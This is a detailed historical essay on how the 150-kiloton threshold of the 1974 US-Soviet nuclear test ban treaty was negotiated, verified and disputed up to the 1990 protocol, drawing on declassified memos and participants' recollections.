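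Under a cap on yield, a muffled bomb counts in full, and testers have a better idea of their own yields than of the signals recorded abroad. But foreign monitors have to convert those signals into kilotons, which requires knowing the geology of the test site. Nixon's terms for a treaty, set out in June 1974 in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256* (Kissinger, 1974), allowed a yield-based threshold only if the Soviets supplied adequate geological information and confined their weapon tests to specific sites.

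The choice also mattered because a magnitude cap would have looked equal while holding Soviet testers to roughly a third of the yield open to the Americans. The memos don't mention this problem. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt equated magnitude 5.75 with about 140 kilotons in hard rock and gave Semipalatinsk as their example, but their conversion took too little account of the test-site bias. By the constants that Evernden and Marsh published in 1987, a test of magnitude 5.75 has a yield of about 170 kilotons in Nevada and only about 47 at Semipalatinsk. Even with a smaller bias of 0.35 magnitude units, the Soviet figure is about 63. The United States had made a proposal with the same hidden flaw in 1960.

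A yield cap removed that inequality from the treaty, but the mistaken conversion remained in use and now distorted American estimates of Soviet tests.

### The weapons agencies' terms

The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed any threshold ban, partly because they feared it would lead to a complete one. In June, when a treaty looked likely, they set out the terms they could accept. According to the description in the Nonpro Archive's *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974), they wanted a cap at seismic magnitude 5.8, an allowance of five tests a year above it for a limited period, and a start no earlier than July 1976. The treaty also had to let the United States modernise its nuclear forces, certify the weapons already deployed and maintain the technical resources behind them.

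Magnitude 5.8 is slightly above the highest of the March options. By Lodal and Sonnenfeldt's conversion, it would equal roughly 160 kilotons in hard rock. So the agencies were asking for a limit close to the final 150 kilotons, plus five larger tests a year.

Nixon gave them part of this. His June order required a threshold of at least 100 kilotons and told the two agencies to plan a programme to complete "all essential testing" above 100 kilotons by 1 January 1976. The order links the 100-kiloton minimum to the work the weapons designers had to finish, not to any limit of the monitoring instruments.

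Later that month Nixon discussed the treaty with the National Security Council. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, Kissinger told him that the United States wanted at least 100 kilotons and had "set it for now at 150". The published minutes contain no reason for the increase. A little later, after five lines that are still classified, Kissinger said that Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Defence Secretary James Schlesinger knew "these requirements" better than he did. Moorer then asked for a limit high enough to test several weapons under development and to keep options open for new ones.

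Schlesinger was less concerned about the number. He saw no great difference for the United States between 75 and 150 kilotons, and thought a lower threshold might even help it. He said that even a complete end to testing would not do severe damage, because missile accuracy now mattered more than new bomb designs. Fred Iklé, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, also argued against a high threshold. He said the benefits would shrink as the threshold rose, and the world would see a high one as no limit at all.

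Schlesinger and Kissinger disagreed more about which country would gain. Soviet missiles could carry heavier loads, and the Americans had compensated with better accuracy and with warheads that yielded more for their weight. Schlesinger argued that the cap would stop the United States from developing high-yield weapons, where the Soviets had concentrated, while letting the Soviets catch up at low yields. Kissinger answered that a cap would preserve the American lead by making it harder for the Soviets to turn their heavier loads into more explosive force. Neither argument leads to a particular number, although Schlesinger's helps explain why he was willing to accept a lower limit.

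Nixon said, "I never thought that a test ban was any damn good." But he believed that Congress would restrain American programmes anyway, so he thought a treaty that also restrained the Soviets was worth having.

### The quota that both sides dropped

Kissinger told the council that the Soviet negotiators had proposed two thresholds. Tests below the lower one, about 5 or 10 kilotons, would be unrestricted, tests between the two would come under a yearly quota, and tests above the upper one would be banned. The Soviets had not said where the upper threshold should be, except that they wanted it high enough for their peaceful explosions.

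A member of the Soviet delegation later recalled that the weapons ministry and the military in Moscow wanted something like one or two tests above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and more at each lower yield, though he was no longer sure of the figures. The delegation realised that this scheme would require complex and strict monitoring, which the Soviet Union was not prepared to accept. A limit that allowed a megaton test would also have been hard to defend.

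The Americans also objected that quotas would be hard to monitor. A state can set off several bombs at once, and distant stations may record them as a single event. Lodal pointed out in March that the United States had set off several at once a number of times. Monitors could instead add up the seismic magnitudes of a year's tests, but that would encourage testers to use soft rock or cavities.

Besides their concerns about monitoring, Kissinger disliked a quota that would restrict American tests below the cap, and Iklé feared that a lower threshold at about 5 kilotons would create pressure to reduce the whole limit to that level. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission had asked for a quota of tests above the cap, but simultaneous shots could have been used to evade that quota too. By the council meeting, Schlesinger had reduced the request to perhaps one test a year for three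 years. Kissinger said that any such quota would make the treaty essentially meaningless while the quota lasted.

### The Moscow summit

While officials in Washington argued, a delegation under Walter Stoessel, the American ambassador, was drafting the treaty in Moscow with Soviet experts. Ifft, Stoessel's deputy, recalls that the experts held nine formal meetings in the first ten days. Near the end, Stoessel asked each member of his team to name a limit. The State Department and arms control agency representatives wanted a lower one than the Defense Department representatives did. The negotiators left the choice to the summit.

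Leonid Brezhnev said in a televised speech on 14 June that the Soviet Union was willing to limit or end underground testing, according to the American embassy's *Telegram 9209 From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, published by the Office of the Historian. Nixon arrived in Moscow on 27 June. Kissinger expected, at best, an agreement in principle that left the details to experts.

The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows how quickly the leaders settled the number. Kissinger reported that the American side had proposed a single threshold of 150 kilotons to Gromyko that morning. Brezhnev complained that the United States was refusing a complete ban, which the public would see as a continuation of the arms race. He then accepted 150 kilotons, calling it "a big concession on our part", and said the lower threshold no longer mattered.

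Brezhnev proposed replacing the quota with a promise by each side to keep its tests to a minimum. He also wanted a commitment to keep seeking a complete ban, perhaps within four or five years. Nixon and Kissinger accepted the promise and the continued talks but refused to set a date. Nixon said a date five years away might simply delay a ban until then.

The Soviet leaders insisted on signing a full treaty at once. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, told Nixon that signing would strengthen his public standing. Nixon was facing impeachment over Watergate and resigned five weeks after the signing. Kissinger wanted time for the protocols, but Brezhnev complained that "experts always think up 200 problems" and wanted the experts told to keep to the agreed principles.

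Nixon signed the treaty on 3 July. In a broadcast on his return, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, he said that it "extends significantly" the steps begun in 1963 to limit tests. His staff had written in a March memo that a cap near this level would not win over the people in Congress who wanted a complete ban.

### What participants remembered

Ifft remembers the American side considering a limit of 100 to 200 kilotons, with some members of the delegation preferring a higher one. This fits the documents, which give a minimum of 100 and a working figure of 150. He also recalls a practical constraint that does not appear in the published discussions. Large tests in Nevada were shaking buildings in Las Vegas, and the much larger Cannikin test of 1971, in the Aleutian Islands off Alaska, had caused a public uproar. The United States was therefore giving up tests that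 would have become increasingly difficult to carry out.

His memory is less reliable on dates. He says the delegation flew to Moscow a few days before India's first nuclear explosion on 18 May, but according to the official record, the talks began in early June.

William Hyland, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau in 1974 and sat in on the summit meetings, told a more dramatic story at a reception in the American embassy in Moscow in March 1984. A Soviet negotiator wrote it down in his diary the next day. In Hyland's version, the American military wanted a limit of 600 kilotons. Kissinger thought this far too high and agreed on 200 with Gromyko, then decided that even 200 was too much and had Nixon propose 150. The Soviet leaders went to another room to discuss it. When they came back, Brezhnev accepted, but Gromyko held out for 200, arguing that the Americans had already agreed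 to it. According to the Soviet interpreter, Kosygin told Gromyko to sit down and listen.

Several parts of this conflict with the records made at the time. The Defense Department's June position set the cap at magnitude 5.8, far below 600 kilotons, although it also included five extra tests a year that could have been that large. Kissinger was already working with a figure of 150 kilotons before he left for Moscow. The record of the meeting where Brezhnev accepted that figure contains no mention of 200, and Gromyko's only contribution on the number was to supply the word "kilotons" when Brezhnev paused after "150".

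Still, Hyland may have merged several conversations into one. Nixon and Brezhnev had already discussed the treaty once, and Kissinger and Gromyko had held their own talks, so somebody could have suggested 200 earlier. Brezhnev also mentioned that the Soviet side had briefly conferred just before the meeting, which resembles the withdrawal to another room. The negotiator who kept the diary was not present and thought the story only likely to be reliable. The council minutes are much better evidence for the order of the figures than a story told ten years later. Neither Ifft nor Hyland traces the number to what seismometers could detect.

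### Could monitoring have set the number?

Detection cannot explain 150 kilotons, since Lodal thought that a limit between 5 and 50 was verifiable. Measuring the yield was much harder, but that difficulty does not lead to 150 either, because the officials' factor-of-two uncertainty applied to a cap of any size in this range. For a test exactly at the cap, nine estimates in ten would fall within these limits:

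| Cap (kilotons) | Who mentioned it in June 1974 | Range of estimates (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | Schlesinger, as not very different from 150 | 37.5 to 150 |
| 100 | Nixon's order, as the minimum | 50 to 200 |
| 150 | Kissinger, as the working figure | 75 to 300 |
| 500 | Kissinger, as an example of a useless limit | 250 to 1,000 |

A monitor would prefer the 75-kiloton cap to the 150-kiloton one because an undetected violation would be smaller. Kissinger used the same reasoning against a high threshold, telling the council that an uncertainty factor of 1.5 to 2 would make a 500-kiloton cap essentially meaningless.

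The best evidence for the popular explanation is another remark Kissinger made at that meeting, that "if the threshold is high enough, it would not have serious verification problems." Monitoring did rule out very low thresholds, because a tester could hide an explosion in a cavity or in soft rock. Lodal's most pessimistic figure for the yield that could be hidden this way was 50 kilotons. Monitoring also counted against thresholds of several hundred kilotons. In the wide range between, the published papers give no technical reason to prefer 150 kilotons to 100 or 75.

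Some of the record is still secret, including a five-line paragraph on verification in Lodal and Sonnenfeldt's memo and most of the passages about particular warheads. It may contain a technical argument for 150 kilotons, but anyone making that argument would have to explain why the defence secretary thought a limit half as high would do almost as well. A simpler reading is that the Americans had a minimum of 100 and opened with 150 to leave room to negotiate, and that Brezhnev accepted it.

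### Sites, rock and calibration shots

Because the treaty would limit yield, the Americans wanted each country to name its weapon test sites and describe the rock there. Kissinger told Gromyko that yield estimates elsewhere could vary by a factor of two to three.

The protocol requires each side to supply the boundaries and geology of its test sites and calibration data from past explosions. For each area with distinct geology, a government has to give the yield, date, time, depth and coordinates of two tests. Their yields should be as close as possible to 150 kilotons and at least 15 kilotons. This gives foreign seismologists reference points near the limit, where they most need them. Neither side has to set off a bomb just for calibration. If only one suitable test exists, the government can supply the second set of data after another takes place.

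These were large concessions from the Soviet government, which had treated inspection as spying. Ifft remembers scientists from both countries going to the blackboard during formal sessions to argue their points. The political leaders were less patient. Brezhnev wanted to set aside "details about water and sand", and the Americans gave up two of their proposed paragraphs but kept the one on calibration. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the last full day of bargaining, Gromyko accepted that paragraph and asked the Americans to appreciate the gesture. Kissinger acknowledged it as a big concession.

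The data exchange also determined who could join the treaty. Gromyko wanted to open it to other countries, but Kissinger refused because each new member would have been entitled to the geological data. He teased Gromyko that the Soviets could hardly want to send it to the Chinese.

The Americans also tried to have the treaty mention that a review after five years might lower the threshold. Gromyko called this a mine planted under the agreement. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the evening before records that the two men settled for an understanding that either side could raise the question at the review. If monitoring had determined the limit, better instruments would have been a natural reason to lower it, but the negotiators put no such link in the text.

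### Peaceful explosions

In the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting* of September 1974, CIA official Carl Duckett explained that Soviet engineers used nuclear explosives to create gas storage, put out oil-well fires and free oil and gas from rock. They also hoped to dig a canal to help divert water from northern rivers to Central Asia, which would have taken very large explosions. The United States was losing interest in its own programme after 27 experiments.

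In his June order, Nixon had insisted that peaceful explosions come under the same cap as weapon tests. The Soviets would not give up large peaceful explosions, and neither side could tell a peaceful explosion from a weapon test by looking at the device. Ifft recalls that late one night he, his American colleague Norm Terrell and the Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev agreed that the only solution was a separate treaty. Ifft and Terrell went straight to the residence of the ambassador, Stoessel, who approved the idea. Both governments quickly accepted it.

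Under the location rule, any explosion outside a named weapons site counts as peaceful, so no one has to judge intent. By itself, the rule would have let a country test a one-megaton weapon in a remote valley and legally call the test peaceful.

Kissinger told Gromyko that the United States had no reason to care whether a peaceful explosion below 150 kilotons was secretly a weapon test, because a weapon test of that size was legal anyway. Above 150 kilotons, it mattered a great deal. He suggested, and said he was serious, that each country supply the devices for the other's peaceful explosions. Gromyko offered to let observers attend. Kissinger replied that the Soviets could block agreement on what the observers could inspect and keep testing in the meantime.

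Gromyko feared the opposite, that the Americans would drag out the talks to stop the Soviet programme. He suggested that both sides promise "energetic efforts". Kissinger said that in his negotiations with North Vietnam, "the parties will do their utmost" had been the phrase for provisions that nobody would carry out. The treaty called for an agreement on peaceful explosions at the earliest possible time, without making one treaty formally depend on the other. But Kissinger warned that the United States would not complete ratification of the test ban until the agreement on peaceful explosions was ready.

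The follow-up talks began in Moscow in October 1974. Just before them, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt (1974), in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, reported a "fairly solid" consensus among the agencies against peaceful explosions above 150 kilotons. Many in Congress also opposed the threshold treaty because they saw such explosions as a loophole. Two rounds of talks had taken place by March 1975, and a third opened that June, according to Kissinger's (1975) *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* to President Ford. The Soviets did not accept the cap for individual explosions until early 1976.

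The 150-kiloton cap on each explosion made the location rule safe, because no single bomb could legally exceed it whichever treaty applied. The negotiators let a group of explosions add up to more than that, so that explosions could still be used to dig canals, as long as foreign observers could attend. The observers could measure the explosions but not examine the devices. At a White House briefing on 28 May 1976, the day of the signing, Iklé presented the new treaty as a complement to the 1974 limit. By then neither country had much interest left in large peaceful explosions, and Ifft says the treaty was never really used.

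India had called its first nuclear explosion, in May 1974, peaceful. Some supporters of arms control disliked the two treaties because they appeared to legitimize such explosions.

### The delay to 1976

The leaders signed the treaty in July 1974 but set the limit to take effect on 31 March 1976. The Americans wanted the time to finish testing large warheads. Schlesinger told the council that three could be complete by 1 July 1976 and that the Atomic Energy Commission would concentrate on yields above the threshold in the meantime. Britain, which tested in Nevada, needed about two more years for its own new warhead, according to Lodal and Sonnenfeldt.

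Kissinger and Gromyko bargained over the date the limit would take effect. Nixon's order allowed a start on 1 January 1976, the date the Soviets wanted, but the weapons agencies had asked for July. Kissinger told Gromyko that January was impossible and proposed 27 May, then 15 April. Gromyko moved to 1 March and then to 31 March, which Kissinger accepted, giving the agencies three months more than Nixon had required.

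Moorer had warned that the Soviets might rush through their largest tests before the deadline, as he said they had done before the 1963 treaty. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, saw no sign of this in June 1974. Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet tests above 150 kilotons between 1972 and 1976, three of them between 1.5 and 10 megatons, and at least 13 American ones. The American count includes the 1971 Cannikin test, which falls outside those years, and neither count shows how many tests came after the signing. But both show that the limit ruled out explosions the two countries had been carrying out regularly.

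The talks on a separate treaty for peaceful explosions took longer than the delay allowed. They were still going on at the beginning of March 1976, when Scowcroft told Kissinger that there was "virtually no prospect" of ratifying the two agreements by 31 March (Scowcroft, 1976, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*).

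## Enforcing a numerical limit, 1974 to 1990

From 31 March 1976, American and Soviet testers had to keep every weapon test at or below 150 kilotons. They could not be sure of staying within the limit, because a bomb designed for 150 kilotons may release 140 or 165. Foreign seismologists could not tell those yields apart. The two governments reached an oral understanding about small accidental breaches, but uncertain foreign estimates still led to years of American accusations of Soviet violations. Those accusations remained persuasive until each side let the other's technicians measure a test on site.

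### One or two slight breaches a year

Nixon's order of June 1974 authorised a provision for "no more than two unintended and slight breaches" a year, but the negotiators left it out of the treaty. Instead, Walter Stoessel reached an oral understanding with the Soviets in October 1974, while back in Moscow for the talks on peaceful explosions.

Iklé, the director of the American arms control agency, did not hear of the understanding for more than a year. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* (1976), he told Ford's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, that he had learned of it two months earlier and thought it "too loose". He expected it to make compliance harder to monitor and to draw criticism in the Senate. He wanted tighter criteria and a formal Soviet commitment to them.

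Scowcroft kept the understanding and told Stoessel to confirm it with the Soviets. Under it, one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, but any breach would be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations. American officials would explain this publicly to the Senate and add that they meant to review each breach in case it was part of a general attempt to exceed the limit. Stoessel was not to commit the United States to any particular size of permissible breach.

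The two governments had a good reason not to define "slight". If they had agreed that 10 kilotons over the limit was slight, testers would soon have treated 160 kilotons as the limit. But without a figure, nobody could say whether a test of 170 kilotons was a forgivable accident or a violation. A foreign monitor would also have had to know whether the tester meant to exceed the limit, which no instrument could measure, and how many tests had exceeded it that year, which required far better yield estimates than anyone had.

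Scowcroft's memo also allowed American laboratories to design bombs for yields up to 150 kilotons without leaving a margin below the limit, although he wanted the next review of the test programme to include ways of making excess yields less likely. According to the National Academies, the laboratories wanted to test as close to the limit as possible.

### Why testers miss the number

In a fission bomb, each generation of the chain reaction releases more energy than the one before, until the fuel blows apart and the reaction stops. Most of the yield comes from the last few generations, in less than a ten-millionth of a second. A small difference in how tightly the conventional explosives squeeze the fuel, or in how long the fuel holds together, can therefore change the yield noticeably. In a hydrogen bomb, the fission trigger also has to set off a separate fusion stage, so an error in the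 trigger affects the yield of the whole weapon.

Designers could calculate much of this, but they tested partly because they did not fully trust their calculations. The National Academies describe a case in which American designers had allowed for the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen with a 12-year half-life, in a weapon's trigger. A test showed that the decay weakened the trigger more than they had calculated, so an older weapon of that type would have had a greatly reduced yield.

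Testers also could not measure the yield of their own explosions exactly. Even with radiochemical analysis, a 150-kiloton explosion could give a reading anywhere from 136 to 165 kilotons, so a laboratory might slightly exceed the limit without knowing it.

The decision to design for 150 kilotons meant that some breaches could be expected, even though no particular breach was intended. Suppose designers can predict a yield to within a factor of 1.2 in 95 percent of cases. If they aim at 150 kilotons, about half of their tests will exceed it, and four such tests in a year would be expected to use up both permitted breaches. To reduce the risk of a breach to one test in 40, they would have to aim at 125.

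### A limit without its protocol

The data exchange in the 1974 protocol could begin only after ratification. Ford submitted the two treaties to the Senate in July 1976 and then, according to the National Academies, decided not to risk a debate during his election campaign.

Jimmy Carter's administration asked for hearings the following year. Philip Habib, the State Department's third-ranking official, testified first, and his testimony appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties* (1977). He said the United States could not be absolutely certain that a Soviet test at or near 150 kilotons was within the limit, but that the weight of the evidence was that the Soviets had respected it for the past 15 months. He also warned that larger tests might resume if the Senate did not ratify.

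Carter did not press the matter. He hoped for a complete test ban and a treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers (SALT II), and did not want to spend political effort on what the National Academies call a marginal agreement that both sides were already honouring.

In the meantime, each government had declared that it would observe the limit. International law also obliged both not to defeat the purpose of a treaty they had signed and still meant to ratify. Ifft finds it bizarre that for more than 14 years, until December 1990, the two countries accepted the limit without the data exchange that everyone had agreed was essential to check it.

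Many senators were reluctant to ratify the treaty because they doubted that American seismologists could measure Soviet tests accurately, but the seismologists could not get the Soviet data that would have helped them until the Senate ratified it.

### The accusations

Suspicions reached the public mostly through leaks to conservative newspaper columnists. Ifft recalls that White House officials had been warned about the uncertainty in the estimates but were unprepared for the intense criticism. Government scientists could not refute the charges because the data were too uncertain.

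Some of the reported evidence was not seismic. *Alarming Soviet Developments*, a column in Air & Space Forces Magazine, described a Soviet test that cracked the ground and made it sink considerably more than earlier tests within the limit had. According to the column, the United States protested to Moscow without telling the public, and the administration rejected calls from influential members of Congress to answer with an American test of similar size.

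Ronald Reagan was more willing to accuse the Soviets in public. In July 1982 he decided to seek better verification terms before ratifying, but the Soviets refused to reopen treaties that both countries' leaders had signed. In March 1983 he said at a news conference that there was every reason to believe the Soviets had committed "numerous violations" of the limit.

The formal charge came on 23 January 1984, in a report to Congress on seven Soviet practices under several agreements (Reagan Library, 1984). Its wording on nuclear tests was unusually hedged. Officials called the evidence "ambiguous", citing the pattern of Soviet testing and the uncertainties of verification, and said they had been "unable to reach a definitive conclusion". They still found that a number of Soviet tests "constitute a likely violation of legal obligations under the TTBT". They used stronger language for other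 practices, such as "almost certainly" for a radar in Siberia and plain "violation" for chemical and biological weapons.

The published finding includes the understanding about slight breaches, but it does not give the number of tests over the limit or estimate how far over they were, so a reader could not judge whether the understanding might have excused them.

Officials repeated the finding for three years. The White House's *NSDD 161*, a 1985 presidential directive, concluded that evidence gathered during 1984 confirmed it, and the public version that February reaffirmed it (Reagan Library (1985)). By December 1985 Reagan had shortened his summary to the statement that the Soviet Union "has likely violated provisions" of the treaty, omitting the earlier admission that the evidence was ambiguous. He quoted the statement again in the report of March 1987 (Reagan Library (1987)).

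The United States kept to the limit itself and responded with diplomatic protests and a demand for better verification. The Soviets denied the charge.

### The critics' case

The critics had a better argument than the leaks suggested. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, set it out in March 1984 in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*. The paper starts from the US government's 1977 decision to correct its yield estimates for the difference in rock between Nevada and Kazakhstan. The correction roughly halved the estimates, so Soviet tests that had looked like 300 kilotons now seemed to be within the limit. Within a year, however, the Soviets had nearly doubled the size of their tests, and the corrected estimates were back at about 300 kilotons.

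The paper acknowledges that any correction for rock is at best an educated guess. But most of the suspicious tests were at Shagan River in Kazakhstan, where the same correction applies to all of them. So whatever the correction, the later tests were about twice as large as those of 1976 to 1978. If the earlier tests were near 150 kilotons, the later ones must have been near 300. If the later ones were within the limit, the Soviets must have spent nearly three years testing at less than half of it, which the Heritage Foundation found hard to believe given their record.

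The critics also argued that the Soviet Union had a motive to exceed the limit. In the late 1970s it introduced new versions of its largest missiles, with warheads in the megaton range, and the paper argues that it was unlikely to have deployed them without tests well above 150 kilotons. The paper counts 15 Soviet tests since 1978 that appeared to be substantially over the limit, some as large as 350 to 400 kilotons.

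Ratification would not have satisfied these critics. The protocol provided no way to check the yields that the Soviets would declare for their past explosions. The Soviets could understate those yields, which would lead American seismologists to underestimate every later test. The Heritage Foundation thought the data exchange might create "a legitimized channel for Soviet misinformation". It favoured measuring yields with a cable near the bomb, but doubted that even this would make the treaty worth having. It argued that the United States needed larger tests to develop warheads for its new missiles.

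### The seismologists' reply

British seismologists estimated lower yields from the same Soviet tests. According to Ifft, their method corrected better for the test-site bias. Their disagreement with their American colleagues, which he calls the "yield wars", went on for years until the Americans accepted that the British estimates were more accurate.

Many American scientists outside the government agreed with the British. Several publicly questioned Reagan's charge in 1984, according to the National Academies. Within weeks of the charge, Pike and Rich (1984) published an analysis of it for the Federation of American Scientists. They noted that Senate conservatives had demanded Reagan's report as proof of Soviet deception.

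A larger correction for the bias, such as the one Evernden and Marsh proposed, does not refute the point that the later tests were twice the size of the earlier ones, but it does change what the doubling means. With the slope they used for converting magnitude to yield, the official estimates translate as follows:

| True test-site bias (magnitude units) | Actual yield of a test officially estimated at 150 kilotons | Actual yield of a test officially estimated at 300 kilotons |
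|---|---|---|
| 0.20, the official correction | 150 | 300 |
| 0.35 | about 97 | about 195 |
| 0.45, as Evernden and Marsh found | about 73 | about 146 |

If the bias was 0.45, the Soviets tested at about half the limit until 1978 and then moved up to it. Testers who cannot predict their yields exactly have reason to start cautiously, so this pattern is plausible, although the Heritage Foundation had dismissed it. If the bias was 0.35, the later tests were about 30 percent over the limit. The charge of cheating therefore depended on a difference of 0.1 magnitude units in a bias that nobody had measured directly.

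The argument from motive was weaker. The Heritage Foundation itself complained that the United States had to use older warhead designs on its new missiles, because it had tested those designs at full yield before the limit took effect. Soviet designers could have done the same, since they had regularly tested above 150 kilotons until 1976.

By 1987 the statistics had also weakened the case that the Soviets were breaking the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet explosions since the treaty was signed had central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many came out above the limit. Estimates for tests exactly at the limit should fall above it about half the time, so a few high estimates for either country are weak evidence of a violation.

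On 26 February 1987, Milo Nordyke, who ran the treaty verification programme at the Livermore laboratory, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the pattern of Soviet yields was consistent with observing the limit. His laboratory designed American nuclear weapons and had no stake in clearing the Soviet Union. Twelve days later, Reagan sent Congress the report that repeated the charge of a likely violation.

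Nobody has established that the Soviet Union always stayed within the 150-kiloton limit. Long after the Soviet collapse, Ifft wrote that he still did not know whether the Soviets had exceeded it, by accident or on purpose, or how often the United States had done so by accident.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

In September 1984 Reagan proposed that each country send observers to the other's test site to help calibrate yield estimates. In March 1986, according to the press report *Reagan Proposes Nuclear Testing Policy*, he sent Mikhail Gorbachev a technical description of CORRTEX, the cable method of measuring yield at the test site, and invited Soviet experts to watch an American test in Nevada that April.

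Gorbachev wanted a complete ban. Reagan had broken off talks on one and was under pressure to offer something else. He proposed that the two countries first solve the verification problems of the 1974 and 1976 treaties. The United States would then negotiate a step-by-step programme to limit and ultimately end testing. Gorbachev agreed, and new delegations began rewriting the treaties' protocols in Geneva.

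Scientists outside the two governments had already set up seismic stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, under an agreement between the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The Soviets also set off chemical explosions of known size nearby so that the scientists could calibrate the site. A station 255 kilometres away clearly recorded an explosion of only 10 tons.

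CORRTEX stands for Continuous Reflectometry for Radius Versus Time Experiments. As the shock wave crushes the cable beside the bomb, instruments at the surface send electrical pulses down it. The pulses bounce back from the crushed point, and their travel time gives the length of cable still intact. Repeating this many times within a few thousandths of a second lets analysts plot the radius of the shock wave against time.

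Ordinary sound travels through rock at the same speed whether the source is loud or quiet, but very close to a nuclear explosion the speed depends on the yield. A standard formula for the distance the wave has covered is

R = 6.29 × W^0.175 × t^0.475,

where R is the radius in metres, W the yield in kilotons and t the time in thousandths of a second. After one thousandth of a second, the shock wave from a 100-kiloton test is 14.1 metres out, compared with 15.1 metres for 150 kilotons and 15.9 metres for 200. Only about 80 centimetres separate a lawful test from one that is a third too large, which is why a small error in the cable's position matters so much.

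The Soviets had a similar system, which they called the Method of Impulse Sensing. In December 1987 they accepted the use of CORRTEX at one or two explosions at their site, and the two governments arranged an exchange called the Joint Verification Experiment. On 17 August 1988 a Soviet team measured an American explosion at the Nevada Test Site, and on 14 September an American team measured a Soviet explosion at Semipalatinsk.

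Ifft reports that the operations were logistically complicated but that both sides were satisfied with the results and more confident that they could verify the treaty. He gives no yields, and two explosions were too few to establish the method's accuracy across different kinds of rock. But foreign technicians were able to set up their equipment next to a live nuclear device and leave with a measurement.

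Under the 1974 protocol, American seismologists would have had to accept the yields the Soviets declared. At the Semipalatinsk test, American technicians measured a Soviet explosion themselves, and seismologists could compare its yield with the magnitude recorded abroad. This much weakened the critics' warning about false calibration data.

### The 1990 protocol

The Geneva negotiators made the kind of monitoring used in the experiment routine. Their new protocol required each side to notify the other of all its tests in advance and to accept more intrusive monitoring as the planned yield rose. Ifft puts the thresholds at 35 kilotons for on-site inspection and 50 kilotons for direct yield measurement. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) gives the same figures and specifies that they refer to planned yield.

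| Planned yield of the test | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Any | The tester notifies the other side in advance |
| Above 35 kilotons | The other side may inspect the site |
| Above 50 kilotons | The other side may also measure the yield from a second hole and record the test at seismic stations inside the tester's country |
| Above 150 kilotons | The treaty forbids the test |

Each side could use three such stations. Those for American tests were in Oklahoma, South Dakota and Washington state, so Soviet seismologists could record Nevada tests from several directions. The protocol combined CORRTEX, which the Reagan administration had pushed for, with the calibrated seismic network that many seismologists had preferred.

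The 35- and 50-kiloton thresholds trigger monitoring duties. They are well below the 150-kiloton cap because a duty that began at 150 would never apply to a lawful test. Inspectors therefore attend the larger lawful tests, where a breach is most likely, and each measurement improves the calibration for later ones.

The gap also makes it hard to avoid monitoring by understating a test. The triggers depend on the declared yield, so a government could describe a 160-kiloton test as 49 kilotons to keep the measuring cable away, or as 35 kilotons or less to keep inspectors away as well. But the real yield would then be more than three times the declared one, and distant seismologists would probably detect the difference. Even with the old uncertainty factor of 2, random error would make a 150-kiloton test look like 50 kilotons or less only about once in 1,000 times. Seismic estimates could therefore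 help enforce the triggers even when they were too uncertain to enforce the cap itself.

Errors also matter less at a trigger than at the cap. If a test planned for 48 kilotons releases 53, the other side has missed one measurement of a lawful explosion. The same percentage error at the cap turns a lawful test into a possible treaty violation.

The Senate approved the treaties without much difficulty, and they entered into force with their new protocols on 11 December 1990. Soviet teams measured only two American tests under the protocols before American testing ended in 1992. The Americans never measured a Soviet test under them, because Gorbachev halted Soviet testing in 1991.

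The rules still apply, although Ifft doubted that either country had the equipment and trained inspectors to carry them out at short notice. The duty to notify has come up again in a dispute over very small explosions. In 2020, the State Department concluded that Russia had conducted experiments that created nuclear yield, according to a passage quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2025). The department said that Russia's possible release of nuclear energy from an explosive canister raised concerns about its obligation to notify the United States under the 1974 treaty.

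## Proposals for a lower limit set by verification

Some later proposals would have set a limit based on what monitors could check, unlike the 150-kiloton limit of 1974. In the late 1970s the American military wanted any further ban to stop at the smallest yield the United States could verify. A decade later, members of Congress and scientists outside the government proposed a similar limit, but their aim was to end most testing. A cap near one kiloton looked like the lowest that monitoring could support.

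### A complete ban, verifiable above some yield

Within a week of taking office in January 1977, Jimmy Carter ordered the Special Coordination Committee, a cabinet-level committee of the National Security Council, to review what it would take to end all testing. Its working group concluded that the United States could verify a complete ban "only above certain yield thresholds". The threshold depended on American instruments and on how hard the Soviets tried to hide their tests. It was very low if they kept testing at the known sites in the usual way. The figures for a determined effort to hide tests are still secret.

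The working group thought that secret tests below the threshold would let the Soviets keep developing tactical weapons and some missile-defence warheads, and would keep their designers in practice. But Soviet leaders would not know exactly how good American detection was, an informer might give them away, and getting caught would do them great diplomatic damage. The group knew of no Soviet violation of an arms agreement as serious as a secret test would be.

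Both sides in Washington could use this finding. Opponents of a ban argued that the Soviets might gain from hidden tests while the Americans kept their word. Supporters replied that the Soviets probably would not take the risk, and that even if they did, a ban would do more good by discouraging other countries from building nuclear weapons.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing, Proliferation, Weapons* (1980) records the Chiefs' argument for a treaty that allowed tests up to the level at which verification became adequate. A staff paper of July 1978 objected that the ban under negotiation would be a threshold ban for the Soviet Union and a complete ban for the United States.

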